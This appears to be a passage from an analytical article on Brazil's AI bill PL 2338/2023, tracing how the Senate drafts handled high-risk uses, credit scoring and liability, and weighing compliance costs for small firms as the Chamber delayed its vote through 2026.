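His argument about interest rates is weaker than it looks. Some people may be better off without an expensive loan, but that does not make it fair to refuse them one because of where they live. Where lenders use credit scores to set prices, a wrongly low score also costs the borrower more in a country with high rates. His point about competition is harder to answer, because an expensive compliance process could protect the large banks.

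Idec had argued in May for adding credit scoring to Article 15 by name. It said that consumers cannot see how the systems work and that the systems tend to judge people by the group they belong to. Its strongest evidence concerned Serasa Experian, one of Brazil's main credit bureaus. When scores used the first three digits of a person's postcode, those digits had an 83% correlation with the distribution of non-white residents. This shows how apparently neutral data can stand in for race. The correlation does not measure how many points borrowers lost or how many people lenders refused as a result, but an impact assessment is one way to find out.

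In an undated open letter, *Diretrizes e alternativas para o debate sobre o Marco Regulatório*, FecomercioSP and 35 other bodies responded for the business side that financial regulations already cover the accuracy, documentation and auditing of credit models. Those rules may well improve predictions, but a model that predicts defaults accurately can still give lower credit scores to a whole neighbourhood.

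Gomes had removed the special liability rules, but his text still referred to the Civil Code's strict liability for high-risk activities. Barbosa Pinto warned that courts might therefore apply strict liability to every system the AI law called high-risk. AI in medicine obviously belonged in the high-risk class, he said, but a doctor who used it should not be liable without fault for that reason alone. He asked for a small correction. Vainzof spoke later and praised the new liability rules, but did not address the warning.

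For ordinary consumer loans, the label might matter less than this exchange implies. Idec held that the consumer code already makes suppliers strictly liable for defective products and services, and the 36 bodies agreed in their open letter. The label would matter more outside consumer relationships, for example when an employer's program rejects a job applicant. Idec wanted strict liability there too, for every AI system, because victims can rarely examine a system well enough to show what went wrong. So Idec and Vainzof both opposed making liability depend on the risk class, but for opposite reasons.

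Aranha proposed requiring lenders and credit bureaus to test their scoring algorithms for discrimination and correct what they found, without classifying credit scoring as high-risk. She said she had discussed this with the Finance Ministry, and that the cost would be small compared with what financial regulation already required of new lenders. Her proposal ties the duty to a specific danger in a specific sector, roughly what Vainzof had asked for in 2022. But it would put that duty in the statute from the start, while he maintained that data protection law already covered biased systems. Neither the May letter nor his speech dealt with credit scoring directly, although an association of information bureaus was among the letter's signatories.

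### From July to the Senate vote

Gomes had announced that the CTIA would vote the day after the debate, but it did not, and he released another version on 4 July. The *Parecer* of the IAB, a lawyers' institute, quotes a high-risk article that still listed purposes, but "taking into account" the likelihood and severity of harm to the people affected. This moved towards a contextual test, under which a company might have argued that its system was harmless even though it served a listed purpose. The wording did not make clear whether such an argument could take a system out of the high-risk class, or whether the phrase only explained why the purposes were listed.

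IAB also found a conflict in the health entry. Anvisa already sorted medical devices, including software, into four risk classes. Companies had only to notify the agency of lower-risk products but had to register higher-risk ones before selling them. A second high-risk label with different conditions could mean that the same program was high-risk under one system but not the other. IAB proposed adding Anvisa registration to the entry. This would have kept the list while using the sectoral regulator's knowledge, an option missing from much of the debate over lists and criteria.

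After one more version in late November and almost 200 amendments, the committee approved the bill, and the full Senate passed it on 10 December. Brasil de Fato reported that the high-risk uses included autonomous vehicles, water and electricity supply, entrance exams and other selection processes, criminal investigation, security, health and education. All would require an algorithmic impact assessment. The table shows the main changes between versions.

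| Text | Prohibited uses | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Pacheco's bill, May 2023 | Harmful subliminal techniques, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by the state; strict limits on live biometric identification by police | Fourteen purposes in the statute, including credit scoring |
| Draft of 24 April 2024 | Include some autonomous weapons; wide exceptions for live biometric identification | SIA to regulate on the basis of criteria; no mention of credit scoring |
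| Draft of 7 June 2024 | Include all autonomous weapons, systems that enable child sexual abuse material, and prediction of crime from personality or past behaviour | Purposes in the statute, which regulators can update; credit scoring apparently absent |
| Draft of 4 July 2024 | Cover development as well as use | Purposes in the statute, read with likelihood and severity of harm |
| Text passed on 10 December 2024 | Include autonomous weapons, subliminal techniques, exploitation of vulnerabilities, and live facial recognition in public with exceptions | Uses in the statute, with later review of risk levels |

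Brasil de Fato also stressed that the same kind of system could fall into different risk classes depending on context. Facial recognition, for example, might be low-risk for unlocking a phone and high-risk for mass surveillance. But those are different purposes, so the example does not show that the Senate's text could separate a dangerous system from a harmless one with the same purpose.

The associations had more success with other demands. They got six more months of debate, and in June Gomes gave them the liability rules they wanted and much of the role they sought for sectoral regulators. They failed to remove the impact assessment, and the ANPD would supervise the SIA, although they had asked for a system with no agency above the others. Gomes's June text also kept the preliminary assessment, the separate fines and the rights that apply to every system. The letter and the speech came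 before the July draft, so neither can be read as Vainzof's view of the bill the Senate finally passed.

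## 2025 and 2026: small firms and the bill in the Chamber of Deputies

On 9 September 2025, Vainzof gave a presentation to the Chamber's special committee reviewing the Senate text, as a consultant to FecomercioSP. His slides dealt with copyright and the training of generative AI, not with risk lists. In *IA Generativa e Direitos Autorais*, he warned that rigid copyright rules for training could bring prohibitive costs for startups and small companies, and so add to big tech's competitive advantage. The same argument could apply to any demanding AI law.

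### Fixed costs and company size

Some costs of complying with a law are about the same for companies of any size. Suppose, for illustration, that an algorithmic impact assessment costs R$100,000. That is 5% of annual revenue for a startup that brings in R$2 million, and 0.005% for a company that brings in R$2 billion. The large company probably also has lawyers and engineers who can do the work, while the startup may have to hire a consultant. If these costs lead enough small firms to give up, the powerful companies that the rules were meant to restrain will face less competition.

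Not every cost works this way. Each high-risk system needs its own impact assessment, so a bank with fifty such systems has far more to do than a startup with one. Explaining decisions to customers also costs more as the number of customers grows. Fines support Vainzof's argument better. Pacheco's bill caps the fine for one breach at both R$50 million and 2% of turnover, so a group with a turnover of R$10 billion could lose at most 0.5% of it, while a small company could lose the full 2%.

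Vainzof had proposed sandboxes in 2021 and 2022. A small firm in a sandbox can find out what a regulator expects before it pays for full compliance. But the relief is temporary, and a regulator can supervise only a limited number of trials at once. A sandbox therefore helps a startup with a new product more than a shop that has used the same software for years.

His copyright argument mainly concerns companies that train their own models. A shop that pays for a chatbot built on someone else's model has no training data to license, although the developer may pass on its licensing costs. Risk-based duties affect more companies because they also apply to those that only use an AI system. Business federations are not alone in raising this concern. Dora Kaufman told senators in June 2024 that the high-risk duties favoured large companies.

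Vainzof gave the deputies no cost figures. The €31 billion he had cited in 2024 for compliance with the EU AI Act is a total, so it doesn't show how the burden divides between a startup and a large platform. An article critical of the bill in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) reported that Brazil had more than 15,000 early-stage companies, about 1,400 of which used AI as their core technology. The number of these AI companies had grown by more than 40% in two years. These figures indicate how many companies the bill might concern, but not how many have a high-risk product or what any of them would pay.

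On the evidence Vainzof offered, his claim is plausible but untested. Testing it would require comparing what companies of different sizes spend on the same duty and checking whether the expense drives any of them out of the market.

The first of three problems in the newspaper's article is strict and joint liability for developers and operators. But Gomes had dropped the bill's special liability rules in June 2024. If the Senate kept that change, startups that sell to consumers would face much of this liability with or without an AI law.

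### A small firm outside the high-risk class

The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), a multisector body, supports the bill's risk classes. In a technical note of March 2026, it argued that the Senate text requires little of a company whose system is neither high-risk nor generative or general-purpose AI. Such a company must inform people about their interaction with the system, respect their right to data protection, and not discriminate against them. CGI.br added that other laws already provide for these rights.

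A company with ten employees that sells stock-forecasting software to pharmacies would first check the bans and the high-risk list and find that neither covers stock control. Nobody converses with the software, so the company would have little to disclose. If the forecasts use individual customers' purchases, data protection law applies, as it does today. The company would not need an algorithmic impact assessment.

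Under Article 12 of the Senate text, as CGI.br quotes it, even the preliminary assessment is voluntary. A company "may" carry one out before it markets or uses a system. If it does, it gets credit for good practice and may receive priority when it later seeks a conformity assessment. Vainzof had wanted the assessment deleted, so making it optional gave him most of what he asked for.

He may have won a second point. CGI.br's short list of duties leaves out the right to human involvement in decisions, which he attacked in his June 2024 speech. This suggests that senators limited the right to riskier systems or dropped it. So his strongest complaints about harmless systems apply more to the June 2024 draft than to the text now before the Chamber.

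Coalizão Direitos na Rede defended the risk classes on similar grounds in August 2025. This argument works well for the pharmacy supplier but is less reassuring for a startup that uses generative AI, because CGI.br leaves generative AI out of its lightly regulated group. The Senate text also requires companies to label synthetic content. A startup that writes travel itineraries with a language model is hardly more dangerous than the pharmacy supplier, but it may have more legal duties. How many more depends on how the law divides them between the company that trained the model and the one that pays to use it.

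### A small firm with a high-risk system

A startup that grades university entrance exams is in a different position, because the Senate text treats selection of this kind as high-risk whoever does it. Marcos Barbosa Pinto of the Finance Ministry had pointed out in June 2024 that the draft let the rules vary with a company's size. CGI.br made the same point about the text the Senate passed and gave three examples:

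- Under Article 7, sectoral authorities set special deadlines and simpler procedures for explaining decisions, according to the operator's size.
- Article 67 calls for different criteria for systems offered by microenterprises, small companies and startups that promote the national technology industry.
- Under Article 73, the SIA sets simplified rules for cases such as research aimed at technological autonomy and projects in the public interest.

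The text also encourages public bodies to buy Brazilian AI, and provides for test environments open to companies of different sizes.

These provisions weaken the claim that the bill treats a startup like a multinational. But regulators would set most of the relief later, so small firms could not tell from the law itself how much simpler their duties would be. Article 67 refers to systems that small companies offer, so a small clinic that buys a diagnostic program might get no help from it. The ANPD, which FecomercioSP had already called under-resourced in 2023, could also take a long time to write special rules for small firms.

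Relief for small firms should also have limits. A wrong diagnosis harms a patient just as much if it comes from a company with two employees. Vainzof wants duties to depend on risk in context, and a company's size is a poor measure of that risk. A small firm may have fewer customers, which matters when a regulator weighs the scale of possible harm, but each customer needs the same accuracy. Regulators can reduce paperwork more safely than accuracy requirements, for example with standard forms and shared testing facilities.

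### Would criteria cost small firms less than a list?

The argument about fixed costs supports lighter duties, but it gives much weaker support to Vainzof's older proposal to replace the list with criteria. The exam-grading startup can quickly find its product on a list of high-risk uses. Under criteria, it would have to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm and defend that estimate to a regulator, and this work is also largely a fixed cost.

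Sectoral codes could help small firms by giving them ready-made answers. However, large companies can spare more staff to help write the codes, and may prefer procedures they already follow. A small supplier that sells the same program to shops, banks and hospitals might also have to comply with three codes instead of one list.

CGI.br acknowledged that risk-based regulation shifts part of the cost from the state to companies, because companies assess and manage their own risks. It still wants to make the preliminary assessment compulsory, since the rest of the law depends on it. The assessment could be a simple stage in development, in which the company compares its activities with the legal parameters, perhaps using a template from the regulator. Micro, small and medium-sized companies, and companies with low-impact systems, could do a simplified version.

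The pharmacy supplier might manage this with a short form. Vainzof would probably still object, and CGI.br's comparison partly supports what he had told senators about European law. In the European Union, if a company decides that a system in a listed high-risk field is not high-risk, it must document that assessment and register the system. CGI.br's duty would cover all systems, including those far outside the listed fields. The extra cost seems small if the form stays short, but CGI.br's proposed wording for Article 12 sets no maximum length.

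CGI.br also wants regulators to be able to add high-risk uses, so a small firm would have to keep checking whether its product had become high-risk. CGI.br would require public participation, a regulatory impact analysis, an explicit technical justification and reasonable time to adapt. Regulators would also have to consider the probability and severity of harm. Most of these safeguards would also suit Vainzof's approach, although he wanted no high-risk list.

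The two sides would probably disagree more about the law's scope. Article 77 of the Senate text leaves systems that moderate online content to a separate law. CGI.br wants the article deleted so that regulators can consider whether these systems are high-risk, since moderation affects freedom of expression.

### Ribeiro's report and the delayed vote

The *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) of the Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023 set the public hearings before the report by the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro. The first hearing topic was the definition of AI and the advantages and disadvantages of different regulatory models, so the choice between a list and criteria was open for discussion again. In November, CGI.br publicly urged the deputies to keep and strengthen the bill's risk classes.

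Ribeiro's public remarks leave his position on that choice unclear. At a conference in Lisbon in early June 2026, he called for a "living law" on AI, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). The phrase suggests a law that can change with the technology, which would fit Vainzof's criteria but also the statutory list that Gomes chose in 2024, which regulators can update. Ribeiro did rule out putting incentives for data centres in the AI bill, though he wanted Congress to give priority to a separate bill on them, as Sobreira reported in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (2026).

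PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026) reported that Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, was aiming for a committee vote by 9 June and a vote of the full Chamber by the end of the month. On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week. According to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026), Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the agenda, and Motta still had to talk to the Senate.

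The talks matter because a bill amended by the Chamber goes back to the Senate, which can reject the changes. Even if Ribeiro accepted Vainzof's argument and removed the list, the senators who wrote it could put it back. This gives Ribeiro a reason to seek changes both houses can accept, such as narrower entries on the list or simpler duties for small firms.

In July, Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi said this left companies in a regulatory vacuum while they had to adapt immediately to the electoral court's demanding rules for the 2026 campaign. Existing law still applies to AI, so "vacuum" is too strong. But a startup planning a medical or educational product still does not know whether it will need an algorithmic impact assessment, and it may find that uncertainty harder to cope with than a large company would.

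Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) said he was keeping the subject on his agenda during the campaign. On 1 October the Chamber was discussing the bill, which had 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

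On 2 December, Motta announced a push to speed up votes, mainly on budget bills and the regulation of big tech (Jornal de Brasília, *Hugo Motta anuncia esforço para acelerar votações na Câmara*, 2026). The next day, Vilanova (2026) reported in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* that the Chamber had passed a separate big tech bill to increase competition and stop large platforms from favouring their own products. The bill, which now goes to the Senate, addresses Vainzof's concern about market power more directly than lighter AI rules would, but it does nothing about small firms' compliance costs.

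No vote on Bill 2338/2023 had been reported by early December 2026. CGI.br has asked the Chamber to allow enough time between the publication of Ribeiro's text and the final vote for people outside Congress to study it. The deputies elected in October take office in February 2027, so further delay could leave the decision to a partly new Chamber.
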